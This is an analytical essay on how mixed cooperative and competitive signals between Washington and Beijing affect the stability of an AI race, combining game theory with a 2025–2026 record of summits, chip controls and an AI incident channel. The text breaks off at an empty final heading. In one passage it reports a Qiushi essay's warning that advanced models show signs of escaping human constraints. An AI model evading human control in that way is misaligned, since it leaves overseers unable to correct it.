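# How Mixed Signals Between Rivalry and Cooperation Affect the Stability of an AI Arms Race

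## What mixed signals are and what a stable AI race would mean

A mixed signal is a set of words or acts from one side, some suggesting cooperation and some rivalry, that a rival must interpret together. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an interviewer that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI). He also said in the interview that American AI laboratories had to keep their lead over China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

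The United States and China compete to build the most capable AI systems, and so do AI companies. Their leaders also say they want to limit the dangers. A rival who sees both signals has to decide whether to negotiate, slow down or speed up without knowing what the other side really wants.

Most of the ideas for thinking about that decision come from two scholars of the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two states that both wanted peace could still go to war because each feared what the other's fear might lead it to do. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why states that want only safety can end up arming against each other.

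### Four kinds of mixed signal

Signals mix in four main ways:

- One speaker gives two messages at once, as Bessent did.
- Words contradict deeds: four days before Bessent reported the understanding, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips.
- Officials contradict each other: Bessent had aired differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, and in the interview he played them down.
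- A line reverses over time: Germany broke off its friendly relations with Russia in the decades before the First World War.

When one speaker signals both rivalry and cooperation, the listener can look for a single policy that explains both. When officials disagree, the listener has to work out who decides. A reversal raises doubts about how long any promise will last. Jervis thought this difficulty was permanent because leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to future policy.

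Ambiguity also differs from inconsistency. An ambiguous statement has several readings, and defining its terms can resolve it. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, and then that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. This could mean that a human must approve every target, or only the start of a large operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Inconsistent statements are clear but conflict, as when one minister promises to sell a rival the best chips and another promises to sell it none. Resolving that conflict requires someone to give up one of the statements.

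Bessent denied that his two messages conflicted, saying that a limit on military use had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that a state can compete with an enemy and cooperate with it on weapons as parts of one security policy. He added that the two sides' common interest in avoiding war did not depend on trust. A state that sends mixed signals may therefore have a coherent policy, but its rival still has to work out whether it does.

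### What the rival is trying to find out

In game theory, a side's "type" is what it really wants, which it knows and its rival does not. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, sort leaders by their cost of acting aggressively, for example by buying new weapons. They compare this cost with the gain from being the only aggressor and with the loss from being the only peaceful side, and they assume the loss is larger than the gain. Leaders whose cost is smaller than the gain will always be aggressive, those whose cost is larger than the loss will always be peaceful, and those in between will do whatever they expect the other side to do. Signals can influence only the leaders in between.

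Cheap talk means statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up or committing to anything. Such statements can be hard to believe because, as Baliga and Sjöström observe, every type of player wants its rival to be peaceful and so has a reason to sound reassuring. But cheap talk can still be useful, and Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models crisis bargaining in which it changes what states believe about each other's intentions.

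A costly signal is an act or pledge that a side with other intentions would lose too much by copying. Opening data centres to foreign inspectors would do little harm to a government that meant to keep an agreement but great harm to one that planned to cheat. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, credits Jervis with the original distinction between "signals", which anyone can send, and "indices", which are too costly, or too much a part of the sender, to fake. A public promise falls somewhere between the two. Breaking it can carry audience costs, which are the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad, but Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that these could restrain a state that thought its survival was at stake.

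Much of the signalling in an arms race aims at reassurance, that is, at convincing a rival that one will not exploit its restraint.

### The security dilemma and two games

Reassurance is hard because of the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side feel less safe. Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could cut Germany off from its colonies and trade.

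Leaders make the problem worse when they assume everyone can see their good intentions. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, assured the Senate that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Jervis pointed out that anyone who reasons this way will treat a rival's alarm as proof that the rival is planning aggression.

How much signals can help depends on which of two games the rivals are playing. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint but will arm if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most prefers to arm while the other holds back. The tables use Jervis's rankings, where 1 is the best result and 4 the worst. Side A's rank comes first in each cell.

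Assurance game:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| A races | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A races | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, A does better by racing whatever B does, so even a sincere promise from B doesn't change A's best choice. Jervis noted that if the two sides play repeatedly, the game starts to resemble the assurance game, in which A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. Anything that changes this expectation can then change what A chooses.

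Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, calculated how much doubt an assurance game can withstand. He gave two nuclear powers a payoff of 1 each for peace and 0 each if both attacked. If only one attacked, it got 0.5 and its rival got -0.5. He supposed that each power might attack even when it should not, through error, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. If the chance of this is 20 percent on each side, a power that expects the other to choose peace gets 0.64 on average from choosing peace too and 0.4 from attacking, so peace holds. If the chance is 80 percent, it gets 0.04 from choosing peace and 0.1 from attacking, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

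The tipping point in this example is 50 percent. Below it, suspicion does not reinforce itself. If the chance for even one side goes above it, both attack. But Schelling assumed that both powers knew these chances. Without that assumption, he wrote, one would have to specify what each side guesses, what it guesses about the other's guesses, and so on without end. Rivals who exchange mixed signals are much closer to guessing in this way than to knowing the chances.

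Katzke and Futerman apply the same kind of reasoning to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a race to build it is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival has more than an eight in nine chance of racing, so it could tolerate a good deal of doubt about its rival's restraint.

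That tolerance depends on the low value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman justify that low value by arguing that a race could bring war between great powers, loss of control over the system, or a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country. A leader who discounted those dangers and expected a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its holder's will on all rivals and keep doing so) would rank winning alone first, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma for that leader.

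Beliefs about the rival can also outweigh fear of the technology. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it builds. If a believable signal from China lowered the 20 percent to 5, the United States would stop, by the same reasoning.

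### Stability, for missiles and for AI

An arms race is stable when neither side expects to gain by speeding up or secretly breaking out, even though each is unsure of the other. The term "arms race stability" comes from nuclear strategy, where it has a narrower meaning. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines it as the absence of incentives to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. He sees it as the slow version of crisis stability, which is the absence of pressure to fire first out of the same fear, because a state can launch within minutes but may take years to build up its forces.

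An arms race can be stable without disarmament or friendship between the rivals. In a model by the political scientist Fearon, two equal states may keep arming until neither could gain enough of an advantage from a sudden buildup to make an attack worthwhile. An AI race could likewise be both fast and stable if neither side thought a sudden acceleration would be worthwhile.

Jervis observed that states that can withstand being cheated need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. For an AI agreement, this depends on the response window, which is the time a state has to act between when a rival secretly starts breaking the agreement and when the breach becomes decisive. If the window is long, a government can wait to find out what a mixed signal meant.

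AI differs from missiles in ways that make all this harder. Governments owned the missiles, but private companies build the leading AI systems, so a foreign government has to interpret signals from chief executives as well as ministers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes races between companies, between companies with state backing and between states themselves. It links races between companies alone to governments that give companies broad freedom and ignore the risks. Much of AI is also software, which is easier to copy and hide than a missile silo. Civilian and military uses overlap too, so an ordinary commercial decision about chips can look like a military one.

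Because of that overlap, Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects alone, because these would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They concede that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken this argument.

Two practical measures of stability are whether the rivals reach a verification agreement and whether they cut corners on safety. A verification agreement lets each side check whether the other is complying. Jervis wrote that inspection cannot guarantee that a rival will never turn hostile, but it relieves immediate worries and gives warning. Cutting corners on safety means reducing tests, safeguards or safety research in order to develop or release AI sooner. The two measures need not move together, since governments could be close to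 signing an agreement while companies in both countries skimped on testing to beat each other to market.

### Two opposed hypotheses

On one view, ambiguity keeps cooperation politically possible. A leader who has to look tough can leave a rival some room to respond, and a threat can make an offer worth taking. Snyder reports that Jervis advised "doing things in twos", such as balancing a threat with a concession. Schelling gave a similar example in *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026). In 1912 Britain told Germany that it would keep to its naval building plan if Germany kept to its own, and would otherwise build two extra ships for every extra German one. Schelling concluded only that nothing was lost by trying.

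Vague arrangements can also hold for a while. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement or inspection rights. Each was apparently abstaining because the other was. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

Formal theory also gives this view some support. Baliga and Sjöström describe a small state that does not know whether a stronger opponent is greedy or fearful. A fearful opponent attacks if the small state reveals that it has dangerous weapons, while a greedy one attacks if it reveals that it has none. Under some conditions, the small state can avoid both attacks by revealing nothing. This result concerns ambiguity about weapons, though, and ambiguity about intentions may not work the same way.

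The opposing view is that mixed signals lead rivals to ignore friendly words and plan for the worst, because a hostile government would speak kindly too. Jervis described how this can happen even among hunters who all want the stag. Once one of them voices doubts about the others, they begin to fear that he will desert, and desertion becomes the sensible choice for everyone. Trager notes that when states come to see others as hostile, they often build arms, seek new allies or strike first. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, counted the "erratic character" of Kaiser Wilhelm II's speeches among the sources of insecurity before 1914. He also blamed the mutual fears of two rival alliances, so the case doesn't show how much damage the speeches did on their own.

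The effect of hostile words depends a good deal on how the rival responds to aggression. Aggressive acts are strategic complements when one side's aggression makes the other more inclined to be aggressive, and strategic substitutes when it makes the other more inclined to back down. Hostile words do more harm in the first case and may even restrain the rival in the second.

What the rival is unsure about also matters. Schelling thought it could make sense to keep an enemy guessing about how events would unfold, but not about one's own motives. By that standard, an undefined word such as "major" in a military understanding is less worrying than officials who disagree about whether to hold China back at all. If the hopeful view is right, negotiators should be able to agree on terms that each side can check, even while their leaders trade boasts. If the pessimistic view is right, rivals are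 likely to distrust each other's offers, ask for more inspection than the other side will grant, and cut safety work sooner.

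## What Washington and Beijing have said and done about AI, 2025–2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither had publicly accepted a limit on its own AI development that the other could verify. Over the previous year and a half, both governments had offered to cooperate and tried to gain an advantage over each other, sometimes in the same week.

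### Two action plans and a chip

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, treated AI as a contest for global dominance. It called for federal agencies to close gaps in export controls on chips and to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI. It also called for more research on controlling AI systems and for government tests of the most capable models. Three days later China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at a conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The Chinese plan favoured shared safety standards and a leading role for the United Nations, but neither plan committed its government to slowing AI development.

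American chip policy did not fully match the American plan. About a week before publishing the plan, the administration had let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, resume selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier export limits. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review H200 licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

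Beijing could not easily tell whether Washington's decision to allow H200 chip sales to China showed restraint. Developers need such chips to train advanced models, so selling them would undercut any effort to hold China back. But a government making that effort might still allow the sales for the revenue or to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, so the decision was only weak evidence of restraint.

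### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" on the basis of fairness and reciprocity. The phrase came from Beijing. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that Chinese officials and state media used it to describe politics and economics as much as the military balance. It is therefore much broader than what nuclear strategists mean by "strategic stability", and it does not refer to any particular weapon or technology.

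The May summit produced a setting for talks on AI. In an analysis dated ten days after the visit, Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

### September 2026: an accusation, a "hoax" and a summit

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The alleged method was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended it as a standard technique.

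Six days after the accusation, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In Ireland the same month, he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). To a rival, such remarks suggest that Trump discounts the dangers of a race and would rather win it than see both sides hold back.

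Yet on 20 September, less than a week after the "hoax" remark, negotiators discussed AI in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one, which included US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

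A spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called this meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue and said it was part of their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Negotiators who handle both tariffs and AI can trade a concession on one for a concession on the other, but a quarrel over tariffs can also stop the AI talks.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, the day of the main talks, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be "a big topic" but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). Xi opened by calling for AI to be kept "always under human control". The presidents agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, but Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because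 he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a November article in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### One outcome in two texts

The White House set out the results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), published late on 25 September, and the Chinese government followed the next day with a list of eight points. Five of the eight matched the White House text completely, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *“习特二会”明确建设性战略稳定关系* (2026). The two governments' passages on AI correspond closely, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

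| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agree on "the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
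| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while Katzke and Futerman mean only AI that far exceeds human ability. The two texts therefore probably cover the same systems. But the White House announced an agreement about the name that the Chinese text did not reflect. When reporters asked, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that Beijing respected the American choice of term and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

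The definition of "super intelligence" hardly matters for a dialogue, but it would matter a great deal for an agreement that sets limits. Depending on the definition, a ban on developing it could apply to a handful of future projects or to nearly every AI product on sale.

A second difference concerns the meaning of words that both governments used. In May the White House named fairness and reciprocity as the basis of the relationship, and in September both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Lianhe Zaobao reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, then explained fairness as settling differences by consultation and not seeking a one-sided absolute advantage. American officials say openly that their laboratories must stay ahead. If Wang's definition extends to AI, the two governments have endorsed the same word but disagree about whether American policy is consistent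 with it.

Wang also gave the dialogue a larger purpose. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes him as saying that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". That would require the two governments to act together, while the formal texts provide for an exchange of views.

### What the incident channel lacks

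The channel's main weakness is that it has no public threshold for use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would have to give the other. Stan found no definition of an incident in the White House text. The American proposal in New York had covered only threats to national security. It is unclear whether that standard would include an AI system breaking into a foreign company's network by mistake, the theft of a model, or an alarming result in a laboratory test.

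The published terms also do not identify who would staff the channel. An alert could go to a trade negotiator, a military command or a technical agency, which would differ in how fast they understood it and whom they could order to act. The presidents also agreed to have their governments sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). There is no public information on how the two arrangements would work together if a military AI system caused the incident.

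Finally, neither government has publicly promised to send an alert, to answer one within a set time, to preserve evidence or to shut down a system that is causing harm. Without such commitments, silence could mean that nothing has happened, that the other side has not noticed an incident, or that it has decided to keep quiet. An alert is also hard to interpret, since a government could use one to admit an accident, to shift the blame for an attack or to find out how much its rival knows.

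Berkowitz noted that some commentators compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison helps in one respect, because the 1963 hotline agreement also left leaders free to decide when to use the line, so a channel can be useful without a list of events that justify using it. But the American and Soviet negotiators specified the equipment and the routes, and each government agreed to deliver messages promptly to its leader. In November 2026 the AI channel was apparently still at an earlier stage. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), a report by Hong Kong's Phoenix Television, described it as something Washington hoped to build with Beijing.

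### November 2026: a speech, a restriction and an understanding

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of how the two policies fit together, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times.

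The exchange on testing was the most promising item for reaching an agreement that each side can check. If the two governments measured dangerous abilities in the same way, they would have part of what they need to define a limit. But exchanging methods is a modest step, since a government can describe how it tests models without revealing any results.

Six days later, and three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The new measures covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers could rent computing power on hardware they could not buy. Unlike a speech, the measures stood to hurt both sides, including American suppliers and their partners abroad, who could lose business.

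It is still uncertain what the department's action signalled. It came shortly after Nvidia-related spying allegations, which China's foreign ministry called "groundless". Officials may have wanted to toughen their position before the summit, answer critics at home or finish work already under way. Bessent's differences with Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, added to the uncertainty. On 20 November Bessent said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to AsiaOne. Beijing could infer from this that Trump had the final say on chips, but not what he would decide next.

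Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent called their understanding on military AI one of the trip's main achievements. He defended the American lead in AI as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The public account of the understanding comes from Bessent, who gave no terms that either military could check.

A one-sided American account can be largely right and still overstate what Beijing accepted. In November 2024 both governments reported in their own statements that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But after the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House reported that the presidents had agreed on denying Iran a nuclear weapon and on removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, and Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to the Arms Control Association.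 In September the Chinese government published a milder line on Iran. Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026) reported that it called on Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The White House said that Iran could never have one.

The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami. A broad AI agreement there looks unlikely, because AsiaOne lists the unfinished business for that meeting as tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and because Washington, according to Stan, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

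### China's mixed signals

Chinese officials have called for cooperation on AI more consistently than American officials have. On 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to continue the dialogue with Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 23 October, Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

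China risked little by making these calls. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and a government can safely propose worldwide rules if it expects its rival to refuse them. China may well be sincere, but because the United States refused, nobody has found out which limits China would accept on its own laboratories.

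*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay published in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is more informative. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, who need less diplomatic reassurance than foreign visitors do. If these officials come to share the fear, China's interest in restraint is more than a negotiating position. But the party knows that foreigners read the journal, and an official who fears uncontrolled AI might conclude that China should master the technology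 first.

China's military displays send a different signal. On 3 September 2025 the People's Liberation Army paraded combat drones, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots through Beijing. These weapons do not contradict the principle of human control, because a person can operate them remotely, but foreign military planners cannot tell from a parade how much a weapon can do without a human operator. Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding leaves the same doubt because it does not specify which decisions a human must make.

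China's drive to make its own chips is perhaps the hardest signal to interpret. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, but that they had ordered few. He thought that China was building its own range of chips and was "probably many years behind". If he is right, Chinese developers who do without H200s will progress more slowly. A government planning to win the race might accept that delay to escape American control of its chip supply. So might a government that wanted only security, especially after watching Washington allow, limit and restrict chip sales within a year. This is the security dilemma that Jervis described, because no longer needing American chips would make China safer from pressure but also harder for Washington to restrain.

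Beijing has also used export controls, imposing them on rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs. Manufacturers need these metals for many advanced products. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore shipments to what it called "appropriate levels".

### The record in brief

The last column of the table gives a judgement of how hard each step would be to fake. Several of these judgements are debatable, especially those about the chip decisions.

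| Date | Actor | Statement or act | Direction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | White House | Plan to win the AI race | Mostly competitive | Cheap until agencies act on it |
| 26 July 2025 | Chinese government | Plan for global AI governance | Cooperative | Cheap |
| 3 September 2025 | Chinese military | Parade of uncrewed weapons | Competitive | Costly to build, cheap to display |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump, Commerce Department | Permission to sell H200 chips to China | Mixed | Partly costly |
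| 2026 | Chinese companies and government | Few H200 orders, investment in Chinese chips | Competitive or defensive | Costly |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi | "Strategic stability" | Cooperative | Cheap |
| 8 September 2026 | US security agencies | Accusation that Chinese firms copied models | Competitive | Cheap |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump | Fears of AI called a "hoax" | Competitive in effect | Cheap |
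| 24–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | AI dialogue and incident channel | Cooperative | Cheap without duties |
| 28 September and 23 October 2026 | Chinese Foreign Ministry | Calls for a UN role and global rules | Cooperative | Cheap |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent | Speech on shared risks and lasting differences | Mixed | Cheap |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce Department | Tighter limits on chips and rented computing power | Competitive | Costly |
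| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Humans to be involved in military AI decisions | Cooperative | Cheap without checks |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* | Warning about loss of control | Cooperative in part | Mostly cheap |

Almost every cooperative entry in the table required little sacrifice, and most of the entries that required a large one are competitive. A suspicious official in either capital could conclude that the other side's cooperative statements are meant to hide the aims its actions reveal. But the pattern could also arise because a government can restrict chips on its own authority, while cooperation that requires a large sacrifice, such as opening data centres to inspectors, usually needs a negotiated agreement. Rivals who sincerely wanted an agreement could therefore have much the same record early in their talks.

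### How each side reads the other

Chinese commentators have tended to treat the summit language as a restraint on Washington. Zhu Feng, head of the School of International Relations at Nanjing University, told Lianhe Zaobao that for China, the word "respect" was a reminder that the United States could not try to contain China's rise on every front. He also saw the three agreed principles as an attempt to give the relationship definite content and lasting institutions.

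Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, put more weight on working-level and military talks, telling the Associated Press that they could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy between the presidents could. A China Economic Net commentary, carried in Qianlong's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), argued that the AI dialogue could reduce misjudgement and complained that technology and trade barriers raised the cost of innovation. At the New York dinner where Bessent spoke, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, urged both countries to make cooperation the main theme and called the road ahead winding but the future bright.

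Much of this optimism comes from officials and state media, whose public comments are part of China's signalling. Zhu, a Chinese scholar, welcomes the agreed language but still suspects the United States of containment.

Many American analysts saw the same language as a Chinese tactic. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that Xi emphasized strategic stability to prolong the trade truce and gain "time and strategic space". By its assessment, Beijing wanted to head off new tariffs and export controls while it dealt with economic problems at home. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would test commitments and limit risks. Both analyses concern the May summit, before the AI dialogue began, so they don't show how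 Americans viewed the dialogue itself.

After the September summit, Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe. But she said strong joint action was very difficult because both had also declared how valuable AI was for global competition.

Despite their different tones, Zhu and the CSIS analysts both think that China wants fewer American restrictions. Zhu sees this as a fair condition for a stable relationship, while the CSIS analysts see it as a reason to ask what China will do with the time it gains. None of these analysts infers from friendly words that the other government will slow its AI development, but they take the words seriously as moves in a negotiation.

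### Why the sequence does not prove a cause

The United States and China discussed AI twelve days after the American accusation about copying, and within the following week they agreed to a dialogue. This counts against the strongest form of the pessimistic view, in which hostile signals shut down diplomacy. But the hopeful view implies more than meetings, and the published outcomes include no limit on computing power, no inspections and no common safety test.

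The lack of agreed limits does not prove the pessimists right either. There is no public sign that either government has yet asked for inspections, let alone for more than the other would allow. Washington and Beijing may have failed to agree on limits because they distrust each other, or because they prefer to race. If they prefer to race, even perfectly consistent statements would not have changed the outcome.

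Other causes were at work alongside the rhetoric throughout. The two governments were bargaining over tariffs, rare earths and the war with Iran, and an American midterm election fell between the September and November summits. AI was also advancing quickly, which could make leaders more anxious both to talk and to win. Causation may also run the other way, since a leader who expects no agreement has little reason to avoid boasting.

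We cannot observe how the United States and China would have acted over the same months if they had sent clear signals. Records of private deliberations would help, especially if they showed an official rejecting a proposed limit because of something the other side had said. Until such records appear, the sequence of public events fits several explanations, and choosing among them requires a theory of when a rival should believe statements that a government gives up nothing to make.

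## How free talk can calm an arms race or feed it

Every government in an arms race has a reason to call itself peaceful, whatever it plans to do. If they all make this claim, it carries no information about their plans.

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that free talk can inform a listener whose interests partly match the speaker's. In their model, only one side speaks and only the other acts. However, Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a player's promise to cooperate in the stag hunt is no evidence that he will, because he wants the other player to cooperate whatever he himself intends to do.

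Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, avoid this objection by letting both sides talk before either acts. In their model, talk can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, but only if very few governments are determined to arm.

### The conflict game

Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, build a game from the private cost, the gain and the loss by which they sort leaders. Here c is a side's cost of arming, μ is its gain from being the only side to arm, and d is its loss from being the only side that does not. One side's payoffs are:

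| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −c | μ − c |
| Hold back | −d | 0 |

If p is the chance that the rival arms, arming brings μ(1 − p) − c on average and holding back brings −dp. The gain from arming is the difference between the two:

μ − c + (d − μ)p

The two sides' aggressive acts are therefore strategic complements when d is larger than μ, and strategic substitutes when d is smaller.

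Suppose that μ is 1, d is 6, and each side's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. The 10 percent of governments with a cost below 1 arm whatever they expect the rival to do, and the 40 percent with a cost above 6 never arm. The rest decide based on that expectation. In the only equilibrium (a set of choices in which neither side would gain by changing only its own), governments arm if their cost is below 2. This means that 20 percent arm, although only half of those would do so regardless of what they expected.

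If d rises to 9, the cutoff rises to 5 and 50 percent of governments arm. The reward for arming alone and the share that would arm regardless stay the same, so the extra arming comes entirely from a greater fear of being the only side without weapons.

### The spiral of fear

The cutoff rises above 1 because each government knows that others may arm out of fear. With d at 6, everyone knows that at least 10 percent of governments will arm. That risk leads any government with a cost below 1.5 to arm as well. Everyone must then expect at least 15 percent to arm, so governments with costs up to 1.75 also arm, and the cutoff keeps rising towards 2.

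Confidence spreads in the opposite direction, from governments with high costs of arming to those with lower costs. Since 40 percent never arm, the chance of facing an armed rival is at most 60 percent, and any government with a cost above 4 can safely hold back. That lowers the chance to at most 40 percent, so governments with costs above 3 hold back too. The two chains of reasoning meet at a cost of 2, so governments with costs below 2 arm and those with costs above 2 hold back. When d is 9, only 10 percent of governments never arm, so fewer governments are confident enough to hold back and fear leads more of them to arm.

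In the 2004 model, no government always refuses to arm, because d exceeds the highest possible cost. If d is 11 and everything else stays the same, each round of reasoning raises the cutoff by 1, from 1 to 2 to 3, until it reaches 10 and every government arms. Every government also ends up arming if μ is only 0.01, so that one government in a thousand would arm regardless, but it takes more rounds.

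For a race to be certain no matter how small μ is, the costs must also satisfy what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. For any cost c, d times the probability that the rival's cost is no higher than c must be at least c. Evenly spread costs meet this condition. If governments with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails and the spiral can stop before it reaches every government.

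The spiral also requires doubt on both sides. If one side's cost of arming became public, and that side was not among the few with very low costs, both sides could hold back in equilibrium. A government could therefore stop the spiral by making its own aims plain, without learning much about its rival. But doing so is difficult and may take a costly signal.

### How a friendly message can work while staying ambiguous

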